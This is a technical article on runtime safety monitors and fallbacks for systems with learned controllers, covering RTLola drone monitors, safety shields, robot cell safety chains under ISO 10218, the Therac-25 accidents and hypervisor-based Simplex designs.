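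RTLola is a specification language with tools that compile temporal rules into monitors. Its developers, mainly at Saarland University and the CISPA research centre in Saarbrücken, have worked with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter on monitors for unmanned aircraft. Like the safety bag, these monitors would work the same way if the flight software were learned.

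### One requirement in words, logic and code

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", ○ "at the next step" and U "until". *Two Ways to See the Future* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) gives this example for a drone:

□(takeoff ⇒ ○(¬takeoff U alt_reached))

After every take-off, the drone must reach its flight altitude before it takes off again. LTL can express the order of events but not a limit in seconds, so related logics attach time limits to the operators. Suppose an aircraft can fly at 50 m/s at most. The requirement "each position reading must be followed by another within 0.2 s, and no two neighbouring readings may imply an impossible speed" then becomes:

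□(reading ⇒ ◇(0, 0.2] reading) ∧ □(reading ⇒ speed ≤ 50)

The formula treats "speed ≤ 50" as a fact that is either true or false, and something else has to calculate the speed. RTLola combines the calculation and the timing in stream equations. A stream is a sequence of values, such as all the readings from one sensor. An equation defines a new stream in terms of others, and the monitor recalculates it whenever new data arrives, like a spreadsheet that gains a row with each reading. For an aircraft flying in a straight line, the requirement could look like this:

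```
import math
input t: Float64     // time of the reading, in seconds
input x: Float64     // position, in metres

output gap   := t - t.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: t)
output moved := abs(x - x.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: x))

trigger gap > 0.2           "Late reading"
trigger moved > 50.0 * gap  "Impossible speed"
trigger @20Hz x.aggregate(over: 0.2s, using: count) = 0  "No reading"
```

The expression `offset(by: -1)` fetches the previous value. The first reading has no previous value, so `defaults` supplies the current one and both differences are zero. A trigger raises an alarm when its condition is true. In the following invented data, the aircraft flies at about 20 m/s, but the fourth position is wrong and the fifth reading is late.

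| Reading | t | x | gap | moved | Most it can have moved | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 s | 0.0 m | 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | none |
| 2 | 0.10 s | 2.0 m | 0.10 s | 2.0 m | 5 m | none |
| 3 | 0.20 s | 4.1 m | 0.10 s | 2.1 m | 5 m | none |
| 4 | 0.30 s | 16.1 m | 0.10 s | 12.0 m | 5 m | Impossible speed |
| 5 | 0.60 s | 12.1 m | 0.30 s | 4.0 m | 15 m | Late reading |

If reading 5 had arrived on time at 0.40 s with the correct position of about 8 m, it would have set off the speed alarm again, because moving 8 m in 0.1 s is also impossible. The rule detects when two neighbouring readings contradict each other, but it cannot identify which one is wrong.

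The first two triggers run only when a reading arrives. If the sensor failed completely after reading 4, neither would run again. The third trigger therefore runs 20 times a second, whether or not data arrives, and counts the readings in the last 0.2 s. In the example, it raises the alarm by 0.55 s, before the late reading arrives.

The formula depends on what comes after each reading, so at 0.30 s the monitor cannot yet tell whether reading 4 satisfies it. The trigger on `gap` depends on earlier readings instead, so a monitor can evaluate it without waiting, but the alarm then carries the time of the late reading rather than the time of the reading before it. In their 2026 paper, Baumeister and colleagues extend RTLola with two ways to refer to future values. The first waits for those values and gives an exact answer. The second gives an immediate estimate by fitting a curve to recent values,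 for example by using the last four altitude readings to predict the altitude in two seconds.

### What the compiler checks before take-off

The compiler calculates in advance how much memory the monitor needs, so that it does not run out in flight. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The compiler builds a graph with an arrow from each stream to every stream that its equation uses, and labels each arrow with the offset. The largest offset into the past determines how many old values of a stream the monitor has to keep. In the example, the monitor keeps one old value each of `t` and `x`, however long the flight lasts.

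Time windows are harder, because nobody knows in advance how many readings will arrive in, say, 0.2 s. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) divides the window into buckets, one for each time the monitor evaluates it. A 0.2 s window evaluated 20 times a second needs four buckets. Each holds a running count, so the memory needed is the same whether ten readings arrive or ten thousand. For an average, each bucket holds a sum and a count. If speeds of 10.0 and 10.1 fall into one bucket and 9.9 into another, the buckets hold (20.1, 2) and (9.9, 1), which combine to (30.0, 3), an average of 10. The method also works for sums, minimums, maximums and integrals, but not for medians, because the medians of two buckets do not determine the median of all their values.

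The same graph gives the order of calculation. `gap` and `moved` need only the inputs, so the monitor can calculate them first and then the triggers. The monitor therefore processes each reading in a fixed number of steps, which limits the processing time. The compiler rejects equations that have no valid order, such as s = t + 1 with t = s, which has no solution, or s = t with t = s, which has infinitely many. It accepts a running total that adds each new value to the previous total, because the previous total already exists.

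The compiler also checks that every value exists when another equation needs it. If one stream updates with the GPS and another with the altimeter, the second cannot use the first stream's current value directly, because there may not be one at that moment. The engineer has to request the most recent value explicitly and supply a default. Some of these checks involve conditions on the data, and in general no algorithm can decide them all, so the compiler is conservative and may reject a specification that would have worked.

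According to *Pacing Types for Asynchronous Stream Equations* (2026), RTLola's timing annotations had no rigorous definition before that paper, which provides one along with a system for checking them. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) does similar work for streams that the monitor creates during a run, such as one for each nearby aircraft. The memory guarantee does not fully cover those streams, because tracking an unlimited number of aircraft takes unlimited memory. A designer who wants a fixed memory limit must also cap the number of aircraft the monitor tracks.

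### The same specification in software or on a chip

During development, engineers usually run the specification in an interpreter, a program that reads the equations and evaluates them directly. This lets them change a rule and test it again within minutes. However, *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that an interpreter is slower than a compiled monitor and has far more complex logic. For a safety cage, the complexity matters more than the speed, because someone has to trust the interpreter too.

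RTLola can also translate the specification into ordinary program code or into VHDL, a language for describing circuits. Engineers load the circuit onto an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. The monitor then shares no processor time or memory with the flight software, so a crash or overload in that software can't slow it down, but it can still receive bad data from the same sensors.

An FPGA also evaluates independent equations simultaneously. Baumeister and colleagues tested this with 512 independent checks. The parallel circuit needed at most 3.77 µs per event, while a version forced to run the checks one by one needed 43.83 µs. At the highest data rate, the slower version lost about nine events in ten. The two used almost the same power. A queue absorbs short bursts of data, but even the parallel circuit will lose events if they keep arriving faster than it can process them.

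They also tested a small drone specification with data from a flight simulator. Its rules included checks that the GPS delivered at least nine readings a second and that the reported speed matched the speed implied by the positions. The monitor took 4.28 µs per event on average, while the GPS delivered a reading every 100,000 µs. The monitor used 1.62 W when busy and about a fifth of the small chip's look-up tables, the blocks that carry out its logic. That version worked only with whole numbers, which keeps the circuit small.

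### Replayed logs and test flights

DLR's superARTIS is an unmanned helicopter that can carry 85 kg. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes three specifications for it. The first checks that the aircraft stays inside a 12-sided geofence. The second checks individual GPS values for problems such as a jump in speed or too few satellites in range. The third compares the GPS with the inertial sensors, which measure acceleration. The sensors delivered data up to 100 times a second. The monitor read this data from the existing flight logger, so it did not interfere with the controls.

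| Specification | Memory | Look-up tables | Power, idle | Power, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | 357 bytes | 26,181 | 0.15 W | 1.87 W |
| GPS checks | 599 bytes | 34,630 | 0.16 W | 2.09 W |
| GPS against inertial sensors | 430 bytes | 23,261 | 0.15 W | 1.91 W |

The monitors use very little memory but a lot of logic. Together, the three specifications need about 84,000 look-up tables, and the percentages in the paper imply that the chip has little more than 50,000. Each fits on its own, but an aircraft running all three would probably need a larger chip or a second one. According to the paper's text, the GPS checks need the fewest tables because they mostly compare values with limits, but its figures show that they need the most.

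Baumeister and colleagues tested the monitors by replaying recorded data at its original speed. The geofence monitor detected all 12 crossings in a past mission. The second test used data recorded while they pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed yard, where reflected satellite signals caused speed errors of up to 1.5 m/s. The GPS checks raised 113 alarms, and the comparison with the inertial sensors raised another 36. Many of these 149 alarms had the same cause, such as a lack of satellites, so they don't represent separate faults. The researchers do not report how many alarms were false or how many errors the monitor missed.

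*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from CISPA, DLR and Volocopter, describes later monitors that flew on the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that carries up to 200 kg. One specification required a remote-control system from an outside supplier to switch to the secondary controller within 200 ms of losing its connection to the main one. When the connection drops, the monitor creates a stream that will report a violation after 200 ms. If the system switches in time, the monitor deletes the stream. Engineers could use the results to check the supplier's work and to provide evidence to the aviation authority.

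Some specifications were not used in the flight tests, and the paper doesn't report how many faults were found. The paper is better evidence that the method fits into aircraft development than that it prevents accidents.

In August 2026, Finkbeiner, Hirschler and colleagues connected RTLola monitors to outside databases in *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries*. They used a map of about 1.7 million power-line poles to find the obstacle nearest to a drone. When RTLola stored the poles itself, a run with 190 searches took 24.4 s with only 100,000 poles, and the full set was infeasible. With a database designed for locations, the same run took 3 ms with all 1.7 million. In another test, the monitor requested the temperature at the drone's position from an internet weather service. When the connection failed during the flight, the monitor reported the failed requests and kept running.

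A database makes the monitor more useful but weakens the guarantee, because the compiler can't limit how long an outside service takes to answer. The specification therefore needs a rule for late or missing answers. Finkbeiner and colleagues also suggest language models as a future data source, which would add a learned component to the monitor.

### From an alarm to a shield

On the VoloDrone, the monitor sent alarms to the remote pilot, and the engineers left automatic responses for later work. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), about earlier monitors on DLR aircraft, had suggested using alarms to start contingency measures that engineers plan in advance. This would be a Simplex arrangement, with the specification as the monitor's condition. A rule that detects a geofence crossing triggers only once the aircraft is outside, so the VoloDrone engineers added an estimate of the time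 left before a breach.

A shield goes further and blocks every action that could take the system out of its safe envelope. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys shields for learned controllers. A program computes the shield from a model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic. The program treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment then responds in the worst way the model allows. The controller wins if it never breaks the rule, and the shield permits every action that leaves the controller able to win.

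In this invented game, a fixed-wing drone flies north over a four-by-four grid, starting in row 1. It can't hover, so at each step it advances one row and either stays in its column or moves one column west or east. Between rows 3 and 4, a gust may push it one extra column east. It must not hit the mast in row 4 or leave the grid sideways. Once it has passed row 4, it is safe.

| | Column 1 (west) | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 (east) |
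|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 (north) | safe | safe | mast | safe |
| Row 3 | safe | safe | lost | lost |
| Row 2 | safe | safe | safe | lost |
| Row 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The program works backwards from the mast. From row 3, column 2, the drone can safely steer west, because it will end up in column 1 or, with a gust, column 2. If it steers west from column 3, a gust would push it back into column 3 and the mast. Flying straight would hit the mast if there were no gust, and steering east could take it outside the grid. So although the cell is empty, no move from it is safe in every wind. The same is true of column 4.

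In row 2, the drone can escape from column 3 by steering west, but from column 4 it can only reach the two lost cells in row 3. The program therefore marks column 4 in row 2 as lost too. If the drone is in row 1, column 3, and the controller chooses east, the shield blocks the move, although the mast is still three rows away. A monitor that checked only one step ahead would allow this move and the next one, after which the drone would have no safe move.

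The shield can replace an unsafe choice after the controller makes it, or remove the unsafe options before the controller chooses. Like Kuutti's cage, either version can also protect a learning system during training.

The difficulty is the number of states. The grid has 16, and adding a second aircraft would raise that to 256. A more realistic model with 100 by 100 positions, 20 altitudes, 10 speeds and 8 headings has 16 million states, or 256 trillion with a second aircraft of the same kind. The program would have to analyse every reachable state and store the permitted actions for each. Real positions and speeds are also continuous, and Könighofer and colleagues note that no general algorithm can compute the most permissive shield in that case.

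Researchers have several ways around this, each with a drawback. A shield can calculate only the next few steps while the system runs, but the published method has no guaranteed limit on its calculation time. That may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and wait, but not for a fixed-wing drone. A probabilistic shield blocks an action only if the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, which suits risks such as rare gusts. One group used this kind of shield, with a limited look-ahead, to enforce 43 safety rules in 31 Atari games. Guardrails on the X-62A avoids solving the full game by simulating a single fallback manoeuvre, so it may block actions that another escape route would have made safe.

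### Who writes the rules and who finds the mistakes

At Volocopter, the specifications came from flight engineers and from official standards for avoiding other aircraft. The team tested them first on recorded flights, including some that broke the rules, then on simulated aircraft, on the real onboard hardware and finally in test flights. Baumeister and colleagues explain that the specification must not change after the first stage, because the earlier tests would then no longer show that it is correct. They therefore put everything that differed between stages, such as data formats and network connections, into separate code around the monitor. Many timing problems appeared only in the simulations.

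Recorded flights readily reveal rules that raise too many alarms. A shortened rule in the 2020 superARTIS paper calculates position by integrating the measured acceleration twice from the start of the flight, and raises an alarm if the GPS position differs from the result by more than 0.5 m. If the accelerometer is off by a constant 0.01 m/s², the calculated position is wrong by ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5 m after ten seconds, so almost any recording would expose the problem. The full specification compares ten-second averages instead.

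Missed hazards are harder to find, and the geofence rule in the same paper appears to allow one. The rule calculates where a line through the aircraft's last two positions meets a side of the fence, and raises an alarm if that point lies strictly between the two positions. The calculation divides by the change in latitude, so when the latitude hardly changes, the rule skips the division and uses the aircraft's current latitude for the meeting point. The current latitude can't lie strictly between itself and the previous one, so the rule as printed would miss an aircraft that crossed the fence flying due east or west.

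The compiler would accept this rule, because every value exists when needed and the memory is bounded. The replayed mission did not expose the problem either, presumably because none of its 12 crossings was in exactly that direction. An engineer could find it by reading the rule closely or by testing the rule on an invented flight in each compass direction. A shield's model of the environment needs the same scrutiny. If the wind in the grid example can also gust between rows 2 and 3, column 3 in row 2 is no longer safe, and a shield computed from the old model will steer the drone into that cell without raising an alarm.

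## Safety-rated sensors and controllers around industrial robots

An RTLola monitor can run on its own chip but still relies on the aircraft's sensors. The safety equipment in a factory robot cell can be more independent, with its own sensor, wiring, controller and way to cut power to the motors.

Suppose a robot arm sorts parts in a cell without a fence, and a neural network plans the arm's movements from camera images. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, an article on the new robot standards, explains that a robot cell does not need a fence, because safety scanners and light curtains can also protect people. Here, a laser scanner just above the floor covers the area around the arm. If someone comes too close, the safety equipment stops the arm, whatever the network commands.

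### From the scanner to the brakes

The scanner is a lidar with a single beam, which a rotating mirror sweeps across the area. An engineer has drawn a protective field around the robot in the scanner's settings. Two output wires carry 24 V while the field is empty. When something enters, the scanner switches both off and the robot stops. A broken cable or a power failure also removes the voltage and stops the robot.

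A more dangerous fault keeps a wire at 24 V. If a forklift crushes the cable and presses the first output wire against a supply wire, the scanner can no longer switch that output off. The second output wire still works, so the robot would stop if somebody entered the field. But if the first fault goes undetected, a similar fault on the second wire would disable the protection.

The scanner finds such faults with test pulses. It switches off one output at a time for less than a millisecond and checks that the voltage falls. If the voltage stays at 24 V, the wire must be touching a supply wire or the other output, and the scanner switches both outputs off. The controller ignores gaps as short as the test pulses, so the robot keeps working during a normal test. Many scanners also measure a target inside their housing to check their accuracy, and switch off their outputs if the window gets too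 dirty.

The wires lead to the safety controller, a small computer that runs only safety checks. Typically, two processors run the same program on the same inputs and compare their results. If a memory error makes the results differ, the controller stops the robot. A factory can usually accept such a stop, so the controller doesn't need the third processor that ELEKTRA needed to stay available. Like ELEKTRA's voting, the comparison can't reveal a mistake in the shared program.

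A watchdog timer protects against both processors freezing and leaving the outputs switched on. It is a separate circuit that counts down from, say, 30 ms, and the program restarts the countdown in every cycle. If the program freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog switches the outputs off.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study by Siemens engineers, describes PROFIsafe, a safety protocol for networked devices. It uses sequence numbers, checksums and time limits so that the receiver can detect a lost, damaged or late message and stop the robot.

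The controller's outputs go to the drives, which power the motors. A motor keeps turning only while its drive switches transistors on and off in a precise sequence. "Safe torque off", a common drive function, blocks the switching signals, usually through two separate circuits. The policy can still send commands, but the drive can't turn them into motion. A faulty transistor might jerk the motor by a fraction of a turn but can't keep it turning.

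Some cells instead cut the power with two contactors (heavy-duty switches) wired in series. If the contacts of one weld together, the other still breaks the circuit. The controller detects the weld through auxiliary contacts and prevents the robot from restarting.

Without motor torque, the arm would coast or sink under its own weight, so its joints also have brakes. Springs press each brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the power is on, so a power failure applies the brakes. A worn brake gives no electrical sign, so the robot regularly tests each one by pushing against the closed brake with the motor and checking that the joint doesn't move.

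The machinery standard EN 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, and the brakes stop the arm. Category 1 uses the motors to slow the arm and then cuts the power. Category 2 also stops the arm with the motors, but leaves the power on. Category 1 is gentler on the machine than Category 0, but a faulty drive might not slow the arm at all. The safety controller can therefore start a timer with the stop command and cut the power when the timer expires.

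Engineers calculate how often the whole chain is likely to fail dangerously. In a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, which Ding and colleagues cite, the detection part contributes about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours and the controller with its inputs and outputs contributes 5. Together they account for about one dangerous failure per 170 million hours, not counting the contactors. These figures come from component data, not accident counts, and depend on assumptions about common-cause failures. One of the design's two calculation methods assumes that a tenth of the dangerous failures affect both channels.

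### Speed and separation monitoring

The protective field must be large enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. The car in the first section approached a stationary object, but here the person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 added up six distances, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* explains:

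S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance once it brakes.
- C allows for intrusion, such as an arm that reaches over the scanner's beam before the scanner detects the person's legs.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

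Suppose the arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, the safety chain takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then needs 0.4 s to stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 m/s as the walking speed to assume when the person's speed is not measured. In the 0.5 s before the arm stops, the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m. The arm travels 0.1 m before it brakes and 0.2 m while braking. Adding these distances and 0.2 m for intrusion and measurement errors gives a protective distance of 1.3 m.

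The person's own movement accounts for more than half of this. But the robot's speed determines how long the person has to walk, so a slower robot can work much closer to people. With the same reaction time and braking ability, the distances are:

| Robot speed | Time to react and stop | Person walks | Robot moves before braking | Robot moves while braking | Allowances | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
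| 2 m/s | 0.9 s | 1.44 m | 0.20 m | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 2.64 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.78 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m | 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 0.56 m |

Speed and separation monitoring uses this relationship to slow the robot as a person approaches, instead of stopping it at a single boundary. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells with a warning field around the protective field. The robot runs at its normal speed while both fields are empty. Its permitted speed falls in a straight line across the warning field and reaches zero at the edge of the protective field. In the example cell, the line could run from 1 m/s at 1.3 m to zero at 0.5 m, which would allow 0.5 m/s at 0.9 m, although the formula requires only 0.78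 m at that speed. According to the paper, a safety assessor can easily understand a straight line, which is an advantage over a more efficient curve.

The result depends on the assumed values. A person who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in half a second, 0.7 m more than the example allows. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small. Assuming 1.6 m/s instead would add 0.18 m for that paper's robot.

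The robot's braking also changes with load, temperature and wear. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the protective distance is normally 1.90 m, so a person 2.0 m away is just far enough from the robot. Under degraded conditions, the paper calculates that the same person is 0.86 m too close, so the protective distance should be 2.86 m. A scanner with a fixed 1.90 m field would not detect that the person is too close.

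Larger safety margins reduce a robot's output. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional speed limiter in a simulation of just over four hours with recorded human movements. The robot averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. It completed 994 laps with a controller that predicted how close the robot and person would get during a stop and could steer the arm around the person. However, the arm often left its planned path, and in a real cell a swerving arm could hit equipment or confuse the worker. A third version that limited these detours reduced the average path error by 63%.

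The predictive controllers need the person's acceleration as well as position. In the experiments, camera software estimated the positions of 18 points on the body, which usually requires a neural network, and a radar sensor cross-checked the person's position. Relying on such software could bring a learned component into the safety function in order to recover lost output. Parma and colleagues note that certified systems for tracking people are starting to reach the market, which may make this tradeoff acceptable.

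### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that build robots into working cells. New editions of both appeared in February 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the 2011 editions.

The separation formulas, previously in a separate technical specification, are now in a binding annex of Part 2. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety around people depends on the whole application, and even an arm that moves gently may be dangerous if it holds a knife.

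The required reliability now depends on the robot's class. A Class I robot weighs at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 0.25 m/s. Its safety functions must reach performance level (PL) b or SIL 1. Every other robot is in Class II, which requires PL d or SIL 2. For PL d, the average rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours, or about one per 114 years. The example arm is in Class II because it moves at 1 m/s.

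The 2011 edition also normally required two channels, so that a single fault could not disable a safety function. According to KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview with staff of the automation company, two channels are no longer mandatory if the calculated failure rate is low enough. That gives designers more freedom but makes safety depend more on the calculation. With two channels, the robot still stops if the failure data for one component are wrong.

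### Why the learned policy can stay outside

These reliability requirements apply to the safety functions. Under Part 2 of the International Organization for Standardization's standard (ISO, 2025), these functions can be part of the robot, a separate protective device or both. The integrator still has to consider the policy in the risk assessment, because the standard counts the task program as part of the robot application. But if the scanner, controller and drives can stop every movement the policy might command, nobody has to prove how often the policy makes a mistake. This remains true after retraining, provided that the hazards and the assumed limits stay the same.

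The 1.3 m field is safe only if the arm moves at 1 m/s or less. If the policy commands 2 m/s, the field is 1.34 m too short. The safety controller therefore has to measure the arm's speed and stop the arm if it exceeds 1 m/s. The contents list that ISO (2025) published for Part 1 includes speed monitoring and functions that limit stopping time and distance.

The speed, stopping time and stopping distance used to calculate a protective distance must also be consistent with one another. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a protective distance of 0.236 m, before sensor allowances, for a robot with a top speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 5 cm. But a robot that slows at a constant rate from 5 m/s to a stop in 0.1 s travels 25 cm. To stop within 5 cm in the same time, it would have to be moving at 1 m/s or less.

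The policy must not be able to change the safety settings or restart the arm after a stop. Part 1 now has requirements for restart interlocks, checksums that reveal altered settings and protection against unauthorised access. These requirements matter because the policy's computer is probably on the factory network, and someone who took over that computer might also try to shrink the protective field.

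Stopping the arm does not remove every hazard, even when the stop works perfectly. If the gripper opens mid-swing, the part it was holding keeps flying after the arm stops. To guard against this, the integrator would need a screen, a lower speed or a gripper that stays closed without power.

### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

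The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right parts into the beam for each treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose.

The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that prevent an action unless a condition holds) that blocked the beam when the settings did not match. The designers of the Therac-25 left this protection to software. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) states that the Therac-25 had no hardware interlocks to keep a software fault from causing a catastrophe.

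One such fault occurred when an operator quickly corrected the treatment type on the screen. The machine could then fire the strong X-ray beam with the turntable in the position for electrons. The Therac-20's software had the same fault, but its interlocks blocked the beam, and users noticed only blown fuses.

A different fault disabled a software check of the turntable. The program added one to a counter on each pass through a set-up routine and skipped the check when the counter was zero. The counter could hold only values from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator started the treatment at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

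An interlock that measures the turntable's position and blocks the beam would have caught both errors, even though nobody knew about them in advance. By removing it, the designers lost their protection against faults they had not found. They were also unlikely to find those faults through analysis. Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the first safety analysis left out the software, which was responsible for almost all of the machine's safety.

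In February 1987, the manufacturer announced a set of changes, including a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors.

Hardware protection has not returned everywhere. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A robot's safety controller also runs software, but unlike the Therac-25's computer, it is separate from the main controls, runs a short program, and cuts the power when it detects its own failure. An integrator who moved the scanner check onto the policy's computer to save money would lose most of these advantages.

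### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The whole chain relies on a robot being safe without power. This is true of an arm bolted to the floor, but a walking robot needs its motors to stay upright. If the safety controller cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the controller was supposed to protect. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because existing methods treat the unpowered state as safe.

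One test cell contained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that carried small cubes between two points along a conveyor. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop walking and stand still. If the connection failed, a watchdog was meant to trigger the same response. The robot could move again only after an operator acknowledged the stop.

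The light curtain and the safety controller can meet the strictest performance level, PL e, but the robot's response has no rating. An ordinary onboard computer receives the message, and the robot's own balancing policy carries out the stop. If that response failed once in 10,000 hours, the whole system would fail about that often, even though the external equipment fails only a few times per billion hours. The balancing policy is therefore part of the safety function, so the argument for leaving the sorting arm's policy outside that function does not apply here.

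Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this stop to Category 1, but a Category 1 stop ends by cutting the power. For a robot that has to keep balancing, the stop is closer to Category 2. A robot that could sit or kneel before switching off would fit Category 1 better, though it would still need balance control on the way down.

The timing of the stop also matters, because a robot on one leg may have to finish its step before it can stand still, which adds to its stopping distance. Another research group, whose work Ding and colleagues discuss, trained a neural monitor to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely and to intervene before a safe stop becomes impossible. The monitor applies the idea of the safe envelope, but it gives a probability rather than a guarantee.

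A simpler option is to let the robot fall and keep people out of range. A robot 1.3 m tall can land up to about 1.3 m from its feet, which would double the protective distance in the earlier example. Cutting the power would then work as usual, but people and robots could no longer work side by side, and allowing them to do so is one of the main reasons for using a humanoid.

Standards bodies have recognised that existing standards do not fully cover self-balancing robots in factories. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume robots are fixed in place or stay upright without active control. BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and that the standard for service robots does not apply to factories.

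The planned standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover self-balancing robots in industry. ISO lists it as a committee draft under review, and DIN, the German standards body, gives January 2026 as the start of work on the European version. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting, reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If the work stays on schedule, the standard will be ready in mid-2028.

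## A learned controller and its monitor isolated on one computer

The safety controller in a factory cell has its own computer. A small robot or drone may lack the space or battery power for a second computer, in which case its monitor has to share one with the neural network. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, built on a single chip, in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. They divide the computer into a "rich" domain, which runs the neural network under Linux, and a "safe" domain, which runs the monitor and the fallback and controls the motors.

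They treat everything in the rich domain as untrustworthy, partly because the network can give wrong answers. The software frameworks that run neural networks are also large and use a lot of third-party code, which gives attackers many ways in. Their timing is unpredictable because their developers optimise for average speed rather than the worst case, so a correct steering command can arrive too late to be useful. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues had outlined a similar design in 2020 in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*.

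### Dividing memory, processor time and devices

A type-1 hypervisor is a small program that runs directly on the hardware, underneath the operating systems. It gives each operating system a virtual machine, a share of the computer that looks like a complete computer to the software running in it. Nesti and colleagues used Accelerat's CLARE hypervisor on a chip with four processor cores.

The hypervisor relies on the chip to separate the domains' memory. Whenever a program reads or writes memory, the chip looks up the address in a table that only the hypervisor can change. The rich domain's table has no entries for the safe domain's private memory, so even an attacker who controls all of Linux can't reach it.

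The simplest way to divide processor time is to give each domain its own cores. Linux can then overload its cores without taking time from the monitor. If domains have to share a core, the hypervisor needs a scheduling rule, such as a fixed timetable. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (Mignerey, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) examined ten scheduling methods and found that only two check whether the promised processor time is available. Without this check, an engineer could promise 60% of a core to each of two domains and discover the mistake only when one of them ran late.

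Each device belongs to one domain. On a rover that Nesti and colleagues tested, the safe domain has the ports for the lidar and the motors, and the rich domain has the ports for the camera and the internet. Linux can't send commands directly to the motors, so every command from the neural network must pass through the safe domain.

The domains exchange data through shared memory. If they used a lock, Linux could crash while holding it and leave the monitor waiting forever. Nesti and colleagues' first test system avoids this with ports that hold a single message. Each new message overwrites the last, so the writer never waits for the reader. The rover has two one-way buffers, and each domain can only write to one and read from the other. Separate pointers for reading and writing let one domain store a new message while the other reads an older one. A timer limits how long the safe domain waits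 for an answer.

### One crash, from the missing answer to the takeover

The first test system is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a freely swinging pole at its end balanced upright. The learned controller is a small neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation. It sets the motor voltage from the angles and speeds of the arm and the pole. The fallback is a linear controller, which multiplies the error in each of these four values by a fixed weight and adds the results.

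The rich domain has three cores. The safe domain has one, with a real-time operating system that runs tasks on a strict schedule. Its control task runs every 4 ms, and the monitor runs every 2 ms with a higher priority. Suppose Linux crashes while the network is calculating:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The control task reads the sensors and sends the state to the network. |
| 1 ms | Linux crashes before the network answers. |
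| 2 ms | The monitor finds no new answer, but the answer isn't due yet. |
| 4 ms | The monitor runs first, finds the answer overdue and selects the fallback. The control task then sends the fallback's command to the motor. |

Here the fallback takes control 3 ms after the crash. If Linux crashed just after answering, the control task would still use that answer, and the fallback would take control nearly 8 ms after the crash. A late answer also triggers the switch to the fallback. CLARE can also shut down a domain that behaves abnormally and restore it from a trusted backup while the fallback keeps the pole upright.

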